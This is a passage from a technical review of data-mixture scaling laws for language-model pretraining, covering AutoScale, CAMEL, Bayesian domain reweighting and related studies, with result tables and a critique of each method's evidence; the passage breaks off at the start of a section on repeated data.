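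Hamidieh and colleagues also compared models whose corpora differ by a known removal, fitting a standard scaling law to each group. The data exponent on HumanEval fell from 0.45 with the full corpus to 0.18 without code. Ten times as much data therefore removes 65% of the data term when the corpus includes code, but only 34% when it doesn't. This is stronger evidence than the coefficients, because the models share a design and a training recipe. However, Magnusson and colleagues gave every DataDecide model 100 tokens per parameter, so the larger models also had more data, and the fit can't be used to determine whether code makes the extra parameters or the extra data more effective.

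### Training on the predicted best and worst mixtures

Hamidieh and colleagues then trained new models on mixtures that the first-order law predicted would be best or worst for a benchmark. They left out legal text and gave each of the other seven domains at least 2%. In each of these mixtures, one domain got 50%, roughly the most that the available text allowed, and another got 40%. For comparison, they trained models on a mixture with equal domain weights. The smaller models have 30 million parameters and were trained on 3 billion tokens; the larger ones have 150 million and were trained on 5 billion.

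| Benchmark | Predicted best | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 50% mathematics, 40% code | 50% books, 40% encyclopedias |
| GSM8K | 50% mathematics, 40% encyclopedias | 50% books, 40% web pages |
| IFEval | 50% code, 40% mathematics | 50% books, 40% science |

The scores are in bits per byte, where lower is better.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Predicted best | Equal weights | Predicted worst |
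|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 30 million | 1.110 | 1.268 | 1.503 |
| HumanEval | 150 million | 0.721 | 0.868 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K | 30 million | 1.779 | 1.818 | 1.935 |
| GSM8K | 150 million | 1.402 | 1.643 | 1.591 |
| IFEval | 30 million | 1.513 | 1.451 | 1.551 |
| IFEval | 150 million | 1.324 | 1.366 | 1.365 |

The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons. The equal-weight mixture should have scored between them, but did so in only three. On IFEval, it beat the predicted best mixture at 30 million parameters. On GSM8K, it lost to the predicted worst mixture at 150 million.

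The HumanEval results are convincing about which mixture is better, with the best 26% to 32% below the worst. But a model trained on mathematics and code would be expected to predict Python better than one trained mostly on books and encyclopedias. A harder test would compare the law's mixture with a sensible guess, such as 50% code and 40% web pages. The most unusual estimate, that a token of mathematics does more for programming than a token of code, remains untested, because the team didn't report HumanEval scores for a mixture with more code than mathematics. The validation didn't use the pair coefficients.

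The scores also do not establish whether the models would write better programs. Among the 52 models, the rank correlation between bits per byte and the share of problems solved was −0.54 on HumanEval and −0.39 on MBPP, where −1 would be a perfect match. Isik and colleagues' translation results show that the two kinds of measure can even move in opposite directions.

### Fifty-two models, but few mixtures

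The 13 Pythia and GPT-Neo models were all trained on the Pile, and the 30 DataDecide models on variants of one other corpus. When the team held out a fifth of the models, most of those therefore had the same or nearly the same mixture as models in the fit. An R² of 0.92 shows that the law predicts other model sizes well, but not that it would predict a new mixture equally well. In the multilingual runs of Longpre and colleagues, a law with separate terms for the main languages in each mixture had an R² of 0.98 overall, but only 0.82 on mixtures kept out of the fit.

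Two directions also account for 95% of the variation in the mixtures: the share of code, and a group of domains (books, science and legal text) whose shares rise and fall together. It is therefore hard to tell from the data whether books or science cause a difference, and how the fit divides the effect between them depends heavily on the penalties that keep coefficients small. Mathematics never made up more than a few percent of a corpus. A domain with such a small share needs a large coefficient to have any visible effect, so the figure of +1.34 is weak evidence about a corpus that is half mathematics.

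The mixtures weren't assigned at random, so the coefficient for books may partly reflect other differences between the models. The Pile models were trained on about 15% books and 27% science, while the others were trained on 69% to 97% web text. Many of the Pile models are also older, and their developers made different choices about tokens, filtering and architecture. For this reason, Hamidieh and colleagues call their estimates associations, as Liu and colleagues did for their 92 models. Both groups found that models trained on more code did better on HumanEval, but their collections probably overlap, so the two results aren't fully independent. Controlled runs that change only the code share are better evidence that more code helps.

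Hamidieh and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- **Model size:** they refitted the law to the 28 models with at least 1 billion parameters. The 13 largest coefficients all kept their signs, and 9 still had 90% intervals that excluded zero. Some changed a lot in size, such as science on a set of science questions, which went from −0.54 to −0.18.
- **Similar text:** they measured how alike the domains are. Code resembles science and mathematics less than web pages resemble books, a pair with no synergy, so the pair effects don't simply reflect overlapping text.
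- **Other families:** they refitted the pair effects to the DataDecide models alone. The coefficient for question-and-answer sites with web pages was +2.52, close to the +2.39 from all 52 models. They don't report the same check for code with science or mathematics.

None of these checks isolates the effect of a single domain. In the validation runs, the HumanEval mixture with 50% books also had 40% encyclopedias and only 2% each of code and mathematics, compared with 14% each under equal weights. Its poor score could come from the books or from the small share of code. Two runs with the same shares of code and mathematics, one with books in place of some of the web text, would distinguish the two explanations.

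## AutoScale: how the best mixture changes with the number of training tokens

If the mixture changes how fast the loss falls with more data, as in Hamidieh and colleagues' law, the best mixture may differ between short and long training runs. Shukor and colleagues' additive law instead implies one best mixture for every scale. In *AutoScale*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024) try to predict how the best mixture shifts by finding it at two small token budgets and projecting to a larger one. They keep the model size fixed, so their method doesn't cover any change that comes from larger models.

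### Tuning the mixture at a small budget

The method starts with one training run that weights all domains equally. For each domain, Kang and colleagues then make two more runs, one with more text from that domain (for example, three times as much) and one with less (a third as much). The other domains keep their original amounts, so with seven domains, tripling one makes the run 29% longer and cutting it to a third makes the run 10% shorter. The method takes 2m + 1 runs for m domains, or 15 for the seven domains of RedPajama.

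Each domain now has three results, and Kang and colleagues fit a power law to them:

L = l_i + 1/(h_i + N_i)^b_i

L is the held-out loss, and N_i is the number of training tokens from domain i (not the number of parameters, as in earlier formulas). The exponent b_i describes how quickly the domain's returns diminish. The head start h_i is what the model learns about the domain from all the others, and l_i is the loss that more text from this domain can't remove. AutoScale adds up the power-law terms of all the domains and searches for the split of the token budget that minimises the sum.

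A curve with three coefficients can usually pass through three points whatever the true relationship is, so the fit can't show whether a power law is the right shape. Kang and colleagues report an average error of 1.00% between predicted and actual loss. That error is about as large as the improvement from their tuned weights, which lowered the loss by about 1% compared with equal weights. *Olmix* later fitted a version of this formula and several others to the same set of small runs. With 75 or more runs, the exponential law predicted new mixtures better.

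### Projecting to a larger budget

Suppose the loss depends on two domains through 1/N_1 + 2/√N_2, where N_1 and N_2 are the billions of tokens from each. At the best split, an extra token must lower the loss equally in either domain, because otherwise moving a few tokens from one to the other would lower it. Adding tokens lowers the loss at a rate of 1/N_1^2 in domain 1 and 1/N_2^1.5 in domain 2. Setting these equal gives N_2 = N_1^(4/3).

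| Token budget | Best split (domain 1, domain 2) | Domain 1's share | Loss at the best split | Loss at an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | (1, 1) | 50% | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 24 billion | (8, 16) | 33% | 0.625 | 0.661 |
| 320 billion | (64, 256) | 20% | 0.141 | 0.164 |

Domain 1 becomes less useful as the number of training tokens grows, because its returns diminish faster. Keeping the 50% share would take about 433 billion tokens to reach the loss that the best split reaches with 320 billion. A share that is only slightly outdated raises the loss much less. The 33% share, which is best at 24 billion tokens, gives a loss of 0.146 at 320 billion.

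The theorem in *AutoScale* generalises this calculation to any number of domains, each adding a term B_i/N_i^b_i to the loss. If the best amount of domain j grows by a factor of m, the best amount of domain i grows by

m^((b_j + 1)/(b_i + 1))

In the example, an eightfold increase in domain 1 goes with an increase of 8^(4/3) = 16 in domain 2. The constants B_i don't appear in this factor, and neither does the budget. Two best splits are therefore enough to predict all the others, without knowing the exponents:

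N_i(target) = N_i(second) × (N_i(second)/N_i(first))^k

The power k is the same for every domain, and the developer tries different values of k until the amounts add up to the target budget. Starting from splits of (1, 1) and (8, 16) billion tokens, k = 1 gives (64, 256), and k = 0.585 gives (27, 81), the best split for 108 billion tokens.

If every domain has the same exponent, the shares never change. Otherwise, the share of the domain with the smallest exponent keeps growing toward 100%. In an example from Kang and colleagues, one domain's share rises from 50% at a budget of 200 tokens to 60% at 500 and 96% at about 680,000.

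A long projection also magnifies errors in the two starting points. Kang and colleagues projected to 10 billion tokens from budgets of at most 0.6 billion. If the two budgets were 0.3 and 0.6 billion, k would be about 4, and a 10% overestimate of a domain's amount at 0.6 billion would grow to about 60% at 10 billion. The 30 small runs would also use about 14.7 billion tokens in total. Because they train the full-size model, they would take more computation than the 10-billion-token run they were meant to improve. Like Apple's laws, the method saves computation only when the target run is far longer than the runs used for the fit.

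### Tuned weights at 0.3 and 1.2 billion tokens

In their main experiment, Kang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on RedPajama, with each document cut to 1,000 characters. They tuned one mixture at 0.3 billion tokens and another at 1.2 billion, then trained models with each mixture at both token counts. The table gives the perplexity averaged over the seven domains.

| Weights | 0.3 billion tokens | 1.2 billion tokens |
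|---|---|---|
| Equal | 48.04 | 28.11 |
| RegMix, tuned at 0.3 billion | 46.56 | 27.86 |
| AutoScale's first stage, tuned at 0.3 billion | 46.13 | 27.09 |
| AutoScale's first stage, tuned at 1.2 billion | 46.31 | 26.97 |

Each tuned mixture did best at its own budget, as the theorem predicts, but the perplexity differences were only 0.18 and 0.12, or about 0.4%. Weights tuned at the other budget still achieved about 90% of the improvement over equal weights. Each mixture was trained only once at each budget, and the variation between runs was not measured, so the change in which mixture did best could be chance.

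The comparison with RegMix is also not very informative, because Kang and colleagues fitted its regression to the 15 runs they had made for their own method, whereas the RegMix experiments used 512. A method built on decision trees is unlikely to learn much from 15 examples.

### From Wikipedia and papers to web text

Kang and colleagues tuned the mixture for GPT-2 at several budgets from 30 million to 1.2 billion tokens. Wikipedia and scientific papers had the largest shares at the small budgets, but their returns diminished sharply. As the budget grew, the best mixture moved towards C4 and Common Crawl, the two web domains. The projections beyond 1.2 billion tokens continue this trend.

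They repeated the exercise with BERT, a masked-word model like RoBERTa, with 110 million parameters and five training domains. As the number of training tokens increased from 0.5 billion, the predicted best mixture included more web text and Amazon reviews and less Wikipedia and arXiv text. They suggest that a model keeps learning from web pages and reviews for longer because these cover more topics and styles, while encyclopedia articles and papers follow a standard format that it learns quickly. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. The BERT result is one of the few pieces of evidence about reviews in a pretraining mixture, but it gives only their predicted share and doesn't show how they affect performance on any task.

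The gains over equal weights shrank as the BERT runs got longer. The tuned mixtures saved 28% of the steps in an 18,000-step run and 14% in runs of 36,000 to 144,000 steps. For the longest run, of 288,000 steps, the paper reports a saving of 20,000 steps, or 10%, but 20,000 is only 7% of 288,000.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy*, from DatologyAI, also found that the best mixture depends on the token budget. Larger shares of a small specialised dataset worked better in short pretraining runs, and smaller shares worked better in long ones. The dataset had a fixed size, so longer runs repeated it more often and the model began to overfit. In Kang and colleagues' theorem, the best mixture changes with the token budget even if no text repeats.

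### Results at 3 and 10 billion tokens

At 3 billion tokens, the projected mixture gave GPT-2 Large an average perplexity of 21.12, lower than any alternative that Kang and colleagues tried. It reached the other mixtures' final average with 25% to 37% fewer steps, and with 28% to 38% fewer at 10 billion tokens. The table gives perplexity by domain at 3 billion tokens for four of the mixtures. The equal-weight model was trained on 30% more tokens than the others. The last row, which is not from the paper, gives the average held-out loss, calculated as the average of the logarithms of the seven perplexities.

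| Domain | AutoScale | DoReMi | RegMix | Equal weights, 30% more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 25.6 | 24.1 | 24.4 | 28.4 |
| C4 | 34.2 | 39.4 | 39.7 | 40.3 |
| Books | 29.2 | 33.3 | 33.0 | 31.1 |
| Wikipedia | 18.8 | 17.2 | 20.2 | 19.6 |
| arXiv | 16.6 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 13.1 |
| Stack Exchange | 16.0 | 15.4 | 15.2 | 13.9 |
| GitHub | 7.5 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Average perplexity | 21.12 | 21.68 | 21.74 | 21.74 |
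| Average loss | 2.954 | 2.941 | 2.932 | 2.916 |

AutoScale's mixture did best on Books and C4 and worst on GitHub. Books and C4 have the highest perplexities, so they dominate an average of perplexities. AutoScale's perplexity on GitHub was 22% higher than RegMix's, but this added only 0.2 to the average. If the domains' losses are averaged instead, the order reverses and AutoScale comes last of the four mixtures. Kang and colleagues say their method aims to minimise held-out loss, so the average loss is arguably the fairer test. The equal-weight model's lead is partly due to its extra tokens, but DoReMi and RegMix also beat AutoScale without extra tokens.

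On eight downstream tasks, the model trained on AutoScale's mixture scored 47.5% on average, compared with 46.4% for RegMix and 45.1% for equal weights. Two question-answering tasks, PubMedQA and BoolQ, account for about four fifths of the gain over equal weights.

The comparison at 3 billion tokens lacks the most useful baseline, the mixture tuned at a small budget and used without projection. AutoScale's mixture could have beaten the others because its first stage tuned the weights on the target model and domains. Only a comparison between the projected and unprojected mixtures could show that the theorem helps. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their trends don't prove that a projected mixture is the best at its budget.

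The largest run is also short by current standards. Its 10 billion tokens come to about 13 per parameter, below the Chinchilla rule of thumb of 20. The runs at 0.3 billion tokens had 0.4 tokens per parameter, so the best mixtures found in them are for a model at the very start of its training.

### When domains are not independent

The theorem gives each domain its own term in the loss, so it has no place for transfer between domains. The first stage does allow for some transfer, through the head starts, but the theorem leaves them out. This can matter a lot. Suppose domain 1 in the earlier example has a head start of 4 billion tokens, so its term becomes 1/(4 + N_1):

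| Best split | Domain 1's share |
|---|---|
| (4, 16) | 20% |
| (60, 256) | 19% |
| (508, 4,096) | 11% |

At the smaller budgets, the head start hides most of the shift in the best mixture. Projecting from the first two rows gives (900, 4,096), an 18% share for the first domain, but its best share at that budget is about 11%.

A further theorem in the paper's appendix is meant to extend the projection formula to overlapping domains by dividing the loss among hidden skills and letting each domain contribute to several of them. The formula doesn't hold in general in this setting. For example, suppose there are two skills, with losses that follow the two terms of the original example, and each domain gives 90% of its tokens to one skill and 10% to the other. The best splits are then (1, 1), (7, 17) and (40, 280), but the formula projects (49, 289) from the first two. The proof represents the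 domain amounts and the skill amounts as diagonal matrices, which works only under the original assumption that each domain contributes to a single skill. The error in this example is small, about two percentage points in domain 1's share, but it grows with more overlap or a longer projection.

### Domain rankings at ten times the data

Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, tested whether curves fitted to short runs still hold in longer ones. They ranked domains of the Pile by held-out loss, and the order reversed with ten times as much data. They also fitted power laws to the early losses on Stack Exchange and Hacker News, and both fits missed the later losses by a wide margin.

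In an experiment with only GitHub code and the Enron Emails, a collection of company emails, the loss on emails fell until about 0.5 billion tokens and then rose. GitHub had the higher loss until about 0.95 billion tokens, after which the emails did. A power law of the kind AutoScale uses can only fall as the data grows, so it can't describe the rise in the email loss.

These rankings show how hard each domain is to predict, not how good each mixture is. A domain can become the hardest to predict without becoming more or less useful to the model. The reversal is therefore good evidence against extrapolating fitted loss curves, as AutoScale does, but weaker evidence that the best mixture changes. It also doesn't directly contradict RegMix, which assumes a stable ranking of mixtures.

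Yuan and colleagues' own method avoids fitting curves. Like DoReMi, it adjusts the weights while a proxy model trains, but it keeps a probability distribution over mixtures instead of a single set of weights:

1. A small neural network reads the proxy model's current loss on each domain and sets the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution.
2. The method draws a mixture from that distribution and trains the proxy model on a batch with those weights.
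3. It adjusts the small network to lower the proxy model's loss on held-out Pile-CC text, with a penalty for moving far from a uniform distribution over mixtures.

The final weights are the average of the distribution. The distribution smooths DoReMi's weights, which swing widely from step to step. The search used 0.4 billion tokens and a proxy model of 1 million parameters, and took less than 1% of RegMix's computation.

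Yuan and colleagues then trained 1-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens of each mixture. The table gives their average accuracy on 13 benchmarks, for mixtures of 17 Pile domains and for mixtures of only GitHub and the Enron Emails.

| Mixture | 17 domains | GitHub and Enron Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 45.8% | 37.7% |
| Pile-CC only | 47.8% | – |
| DoReMi | 47.9% | 38.2% |
| RegMix | 48.2% | 33.2% |
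| AutoScale | 46.2% | 35.5% |
| Bayesian reweighting | 48.5% | 38.4% |

AutoScale did worse than training on Pile-CC alone, and with two domains it did worse than weights set by hand. But Yuan and colleagues tuned the weights with the 1-million-parameter proxy, whereas Kang and colleagues tuned them with the target model, so the poor result may come from the jump in model size as much as from the projection. The new method beat RegMix by 0.3 points on 17 domains, which is about the size of the variation between runs that Liu, Zheng and colleagues measured.

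The Bayesian method's mixture, with 59% of the tokens from Pile-CC and 31% from Wikipedia, had the highest average score. According to the trend in *AutoScale*, a budget of 150 billion tokens should favour web text over Wikipedia much more strongly, particularly since training would have repeated the Pile's Wikipedia articles at least nine times. Training the same model with, say, 10% Wikipedia and the other 21% moved to Pile-CC would show whether the large Wikipedia share helped or the model did well in spite of it.

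## CAMEL: how the best mixture changes with model size

CAMEL (capacity-aware mixture law) projects the best mixture to larger models at a fixed token budget, whereas AutoScale projects it to longer runs at a fixed model size. Li and colleagues start from the premise that domains compete for a model's limited capacity, meaning the room in its parameters for what it learns.

An earlier experiment by the same group suggests how strong this competition can be. The researchers mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models of different sizes. The models memorised very few of the biographies up to a critical size, beyond which they suddenly memorised most of them. A likely explanation is that a small model lowers its average loss more by learning common patterns in web text, so the biographies get almost no capacity until the model is large enough to have some to spare.

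### Dividing capacity between two domains

Suppose a model trains on two domains, and the loss on each is A/m, where m is the capacity the domain receives. The training loss is w_1A_1/m_1 + w_2A_2/m_2, and the two capacities add up to the model size N. CAMEL assumes that training finds the division with the lowest training loss. At that point, as with tokens in AutoScale's best split, an extra bit of capacity lowers the loss equally in either domain. Extra capacity lowers the loss at a rate of w_1A_1/m_1^2 in domain 1 and w_2A_2/m_2^2 in domain 2. Setting these equal gives:

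m_1/m_2 = √(w_1A_1) / √(w_2A_2)

If the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 and A is the same for both domains, the square roots of the weights are 0.447 and 0.894, so domain 1 gets one third of the capacity and domain 2 gets two thirds. Domain 1 gets more than its 20% weight because the first bits of capacity given to a domain reduce its loss the most.

The domains affect each other even if they have nothing in common. In this example, the losses on domains 1 and 2 are 3 and 1.5, in units of A/N. If the developer raises domain 1's weight to 0.5, the capacity splits evenly and both losses become 2, so the loss on domain 2 rises by a third.

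### From capacity to a mixing law

The full version gives each domain its own exponent, so that its loss is A_i/m_i^a_i plus a constant. Like Data Mixing Laws, it also assumes that all text consists of a few hidden domains. If t_ij is the fraction of training domain j that belongs to hidden domain i, the hidden domain's weight in the mixture is h_i = t_i1 w_1 + ... + t_in w_n. The law for k hidden domains is:

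L = C + K_1/(h_1^α_1 N^β_1) + ... + K_k/(h_k^α_k N^β_k)

L is the validation loss, C and the K's are constants, α_i = a_i/(a_i + 1) and β_i = a_i. In the example above, a is 1, so each term is K/(√h × N). Li and colleagues tried different numbers of hidden domains, and five gave the lowest prediction error.

The derivation assumes that the hidden weights vary little between mixtures, so it treats a sum over all domains, √(w_1A_1) + √(w_2A_2) in the example, as a constant. Moving from weights of (0.2, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.5) changes that sum by only 5%, so the predicted losses stay close to the exact ones. The simplification affects the best mixture more. For a target of 20% domain 1 and 80% domain 2, the best training mixture is also 20% and 80% in the exact problem, but 28% and 72% under the simplified formula. Training on the 28% and 72% mixture would raise the target loss by about 1%. Fitting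 the coefficients to real runs may correct some of this error.

The derivation also assumes that the exponents a_i are nearly equal, which sits awkwardly with the purpose of the law. If they were exactly equal, the same power of N would divide every term, and the mixture with the lowest loss would be the same at every size. Suppose instead that a is 1 for domain 1 and 0.5 for domain 2, with K = 1 for both:

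| Model size (relative) | Best weight, domain 1 | Best weight, domain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 41% |
| 16 | 35% | 65% |
| 256 | 17% | 83% |

Domain 2's loss falls more slowly as model size increases, so it makes up a growing share of the remaining loss, and the best mixture shifts towards domain 2.

### Mathematics and knowledge text scale differently

To test whether increasing model size helps equally on different domains, Li and colleagues trained a small, a medium and a large model on the same mixture of mathematics and knowledge text (textbooks, academic material and reference works). They recorded the training loss on each domain after 2,000 steps. On mathematics, the medium model achieved about 42% of the large model's improvement over the small one, but on knowledge text it achieved only about 23%.

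The CAMEL paper concludes that training redistributes capacity between domains as models grow. But in the paper's own mathematical model, domains with equal exponents keep the same shares of capacity at every size, so the two ratios would be equal. The measurement is better evidence that the exponents differ. For example, if the medium model had 1.5 times the capacity of the small one and the large model had 10 times, exponents of 1.2 and 0.3 would give ratios of 2.4 and 4.4 with no redistribution. The measurement therefore supports the claim that the best mixture changes with model size, but it undermines the assumption that the exponents are nearly equal.

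The law also can't reproduce the jump in the biography experiment, because a smooth power law gives every domain some capacity, so each domain's loss falls gradually with model size. If a threshold lies between the sizes used for fitting and the target size, the projection will miss it.

### From validation losses to benchmark accuracy

Because a lower loss doesn't always bring better benchmark scores, CAMEL adds a formula that converts losses into accuracy:

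accuracy = C + A / (1 + exp(k_1L_1 + ... + k_nL_n + B))

CAMEL models each benchmark score as an S-shaped function of the weighted sum k_1L_1 + ... + k_nL_n, where L_1 to L_n are the losses on many different validation sets. The curve runs between a lowest and a highest score, and each benchmark has its own constants. For each benchmark, the researchers treat the weighted sum as a single loss and fit the mixing law to it to predict the score from the mixture weights and the model size. The developer decides how much each benchmark counts and searches for the mixture with the highest weighted average of predicted scores.

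This step is less secure than the low errors Li and colleagues report on 14 benchmarks make it appear. They needed more than 200 validation sets to get an accurate fit, which gave the formula more coefficients than the 80 model checkpoints they fitted it to, so many different sets of coefficients fit equally well. They tested the formula on another 20 checkpoints, but this test was easy if checkpoints from the same training run ended up in both groups.

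### The test on a 55-billion-parameter model

The main test uses mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of the network into many small parts called experts and use only a few of them for each token, so the number of active parameters is much smaller than the total. The fit used six model sizes, from 590 million total parameters (12 million active) to 7 billion (150 million active). The target model had 55 billion total parameters (1.2 billion active), eight times as many active parameters as the largest model in the fit.

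The researchers varied only the mixture used in mid-training, a late phase in which developers continue training on selected, higher-quality data. Each model went through ordinary pretraining, then trained on 20 billion more tokens of English, Chinese, code, mathematics and knowledge text. Starting from a mixture designed by hand, the researchers raised or lowered one domain's share by 20% at a time, for example from 20% to 24% or 16%, which gave 11 mixtures per model size.

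The table gives the 55-billion-parameter model's scores with each method's mixture. The average also includes two other benchmarks. MATH contains competition problems, and C-Eval contains Chinese exam questions.

| Mixture | Weighted average | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by hand | 0.496 | 0.573 | 0.652 | 0.325 | 0.354 | 0.637 |
| Best for small models, used unchanged | 0.514 | 0.569 | 0.674 | 0.336 | 0.450 | 0.627 |
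| Data Mixing Laws | 0.519 | 0.579 | 0.696 | 0.393 | 0.353 | 0.631 |
| Apple's law | 0.526 | 0.566 | 0.705 | 0.399 | 0.421 | 0.628 |
| CAMEL | 0.532 | 0.577 | 0.693 | 0.372 | 0.451 | 0.653 |

CAMEL's average score is only 0.006 higher than that of Apple's law, and 0.0045 of that lead comes from HumanEval, which counts for 15% of the average. CAMEL's lead on HumanEval amounts to five of the benchmark's 164 problems. CAMEL did worse on both mathematics benchmarks, and its gains on the other four benchmarks roughly offset those losses.

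The researchers also tried three other sets of benchmark weights, which favour mathematics, code and knowledge. CAMEL beat Apple's law on each, by 0.003, 0.008 and 0.006 respectively. Winning all four comparisons makes chance a less likely explanation, but the results aren't independent because all four mixtures come from the same set of small runs.

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) recommends accepting a change in data as an improvement only if the gain exceeds the variation between runs that differ only in their random seed. The CAMEL experiment trained one model per mixture and didn't measure this variation. A rough estimate would not have required training more models, because *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that the variation in a model's score over its last few checkpoints closely tracks the variation caused by random initialisation and data order, with R² values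 of 0.82 and 0.86.

CAMEL also differed from the other methods in its small runs, which tested more mixtures at the smallest and largest sizes and fewer in between. The other methods spread their runs evenly over the sizes. Li and colleagues had found that CAMEL's hourglass strategy gives lower prediction errors than an even spread for the same amount of computation, so some of CAMEL's lead may come from the choice of runs rather than the formula.

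The evidence that model size matters is firmer. CAMEL's mixture beat the mixture transferred unchanged from small models on all seven benchmarks, and HumanEval contributes almost none of the 0.018 difference in the average. However, the paper cites DoReMi for this baseline. If the weights came from DoReMi's loss-based procedure rather than the small models' benchmark scores, part of the difference comes from the optimization target rather than model size. The hand-designed mixture is a surprisingly weak baseline, given that the researchers picked it by testing many mixtures directly on the target model.

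Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, found that a mid-training mixture can transfer between model sizes without adjustment. They briefly trained one copy of a model on each domain, averaged the copies' parameters with different weights, and used the weights from the average that scored best on benchmarks as the mixture. Weights found with a model of 8 billion total parameters also worked on one of 16 billion, where they beat the team's hand-tuned mixture. This is consistent with CAMEL, which predicts the shift from the number of active parameters, because both models have 1.4 billion.

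The margins in *MergeMix* are similarly small. On the 8-billion-parameter model, its mixture scored 58.4% on average, against 58.1% for a version of RegMix, 57.9% for the hand-tuned mixture and 54.2% for sampling each domain in proportion to its size. In mid-training, avoiding a poor mixture seems to matter far more than choosing between good methods.

### More knowledge text for larger models

The fitted law predicts that the best mixture contains more knowledge text and less mathematics and code as the model grows. These predictions do not come from separate searches at each size.

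Facts use up a model's parameters in a way that skills may not. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that a well-trained model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A model can't work out the year an organisation was founded from other facts, so it has to store it. If the year could be any of 500, that takes about 9 bits, or four or five parameters. A small model trained on a lot of knowledge text will fail to retain much of it.

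Bojie Li tested this idea in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) by asking 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, factual questions of varying obscurity. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.91). Newer models were no more accurate than older ones of the same size, although they do better on reasoning benchmarks. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted factual knowledge better than active parameters did (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). CAMEL plots the shift in the best mixture against active parameters, but total and active parameters grow together in its models, so the fit can't show which matters.

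*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) provides separate evidence that the best data changes with scale. Its experiments, which included over 500 training runs, selected documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, and larger models did best with less aggressive selection. The experiments selected documents rather than domain weights, but the result fits the idea that larger models can use a wider range of text.

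In CAMEL's mid-training runs, models of every size trained on 20 billion tokens, which is about 1,700 tokens per active parameter for the smallest model and 17 for the target. Some of the apparent effect of size on the best mixture may therefore come from the change in tokens per parameter. The law has no term for the number of tokens, and AutoScale's experiments suggest that the best mixture also depends on the token budget, so the predicted shares may not hold for a longer mid-training phase.

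### A shared core and separate specialised skills

Dai and Zheng offer a theory of why domains interact. They treat each domain's content as a list of skills, ordered from common to rare, whose frequencies follow a power law. All domains share the common skills, such as grammar and basic arithmetic, but each has its own rarer skills. A model has room for N skills and learns those that lower its training loss the most.

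The shared core changes how the model's capacity splits between domains. Suppose the model has room for 100 skills, 40 of them are shared, and the two domains again have weights of 0.2 and 0.8, with each domain's loss falling as one over the number of its skills the model has learned. The best division still gives domain 2 twice as many learned skills as domain 1, 93.3 against 46.7. But 40 of these are the same skills in both domains, so of the remaining 60 places, only 6.7 go to domain 1's specialised skills and 53.3 to domain 2's. The model can do fairly well on the core skills of a low-weight domain while learning almost nothing specific to that domain.

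Dai and Zheng point out that if model capacity were the only limit on performance, the best training weights would always equal the target weights, because training minimises the average loss under the training weights. Experiments contradict this, including Apple's, where the best mixture matched the target only if the target was a single domain.

The theory therefore adds noise from limited data. Even when a model has room for a skill, it learns the skill imperfectly if it has seen few examples. The loss on domain i becomes:

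L_i = c_i/x_i^b_i + A_i/(D w_i)^a_i + E_i

Here x_i is the number of the domain's skills that the model learns, which depends on the weights of all the domains, and D w_i is the number of tokens from the domain. The constant A_i is large for domains that are hard to learn, and E_i is the loss that remains at any scale. Suppose a developer cares equally about two domains, a is 1 for both, and they differ only in that A is four times as large for domain 2. If noise dominates, domain 2 should get two thirds of the tokens, since the best weights are proportional to the square roots of A. If the token budget D grows while the model size stays the same, the noise shrinks and the best mixture moves back towards equal weights.

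On RegMix's 64 larger models, the full theory predicted losses more accurately than the earlier laws. Leaving out its noise term raised the average error from 1.53% to 2.06%. The full theory has 85 coefficients for the 17 domains, while Apple's additive law has 595, or 35 per domain, for fewer than 64 mixtures, so the additive law may have done worse partly for lack of data. The exponential law's much higher error of 6.99% may be a mistake. Its average absolute error is only 0.059, close to the additive law's 0.052, while BiMix has a relative error of 2.96% but an absolute error of 0.144. The figures for the exponential law and BiMix are probably swapped in one of the columns, in which case the exponential law's relative error may be about 3%.

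The theory assumes that domains share no rare skills, which is unrealistic, since code and mathematics surely share some. Dai and Zheng tested this assumption on synthetic data, and the error stayed low even when domains shared 40% of their rare skills. However, the theory doesn't account for specialised training in one domain helping another, as code seems to help arithmetic. It also predicts only losses on the training domains, not benchmark scores.

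CAMEL tested mixtures with four domains and with seven, and in both cases the mixture it predicted for the larger scale beat the one that was best at the smaller scale. But both tests increased model size and token budget together, so the results don't show how much of the shift in the best mixture came from model size. Repeating the larger runs with the smaller token budget would separate the two effects.

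The choice of data does not always matter less for larger models. Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, expected it to, because a larger model should have room for both general and specialised knowledge. They continued training models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 58.7 billion tokens of either general Portuguese web pages or legal pages filtered from them. The legal models did better on Brazilian bar exam questions at every size, and the gap showed no clear trend. The 1.5-billion-parameter legal model reached its best result with 1.6 times fewer tokens than the general model, and the 14-billion-parameter one with 4.3 times fewer. The noise term could explain why a gap persists, since the legal models were trained on far more legal text at every size. The evidence covers only four sizes and one web corpus,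 and the legal models could train on their 8.4 billion tokens up to seven times, so repetition may also have affected the results.

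## WikiText and PubMed: why repeated data misleads small runs

Like the legal pages in Malaquias Junior and colleagues' experiment, most specialised domains are scarce, and how often a model reads one depends on the length of the run:

repetition count = share × token budget / tokens in the dataset

Suppose a developer has 117 million tokens of encyclopedia articles and gives them 30% of the mixture. A trial run of 0.5 billion tokens uses 150 million tokens of articles, so the model trains on each article 1.3 times on average. A run sixteen times longer uses 2.4 billion tokens of articles, so the model trains on each one 20.5 times. Although the mixture weights are the same, most of the article text in the longer run is repeated, so the trial makes a large share of articles look better than it is for the longer run.

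### Shrinking the data along with the run

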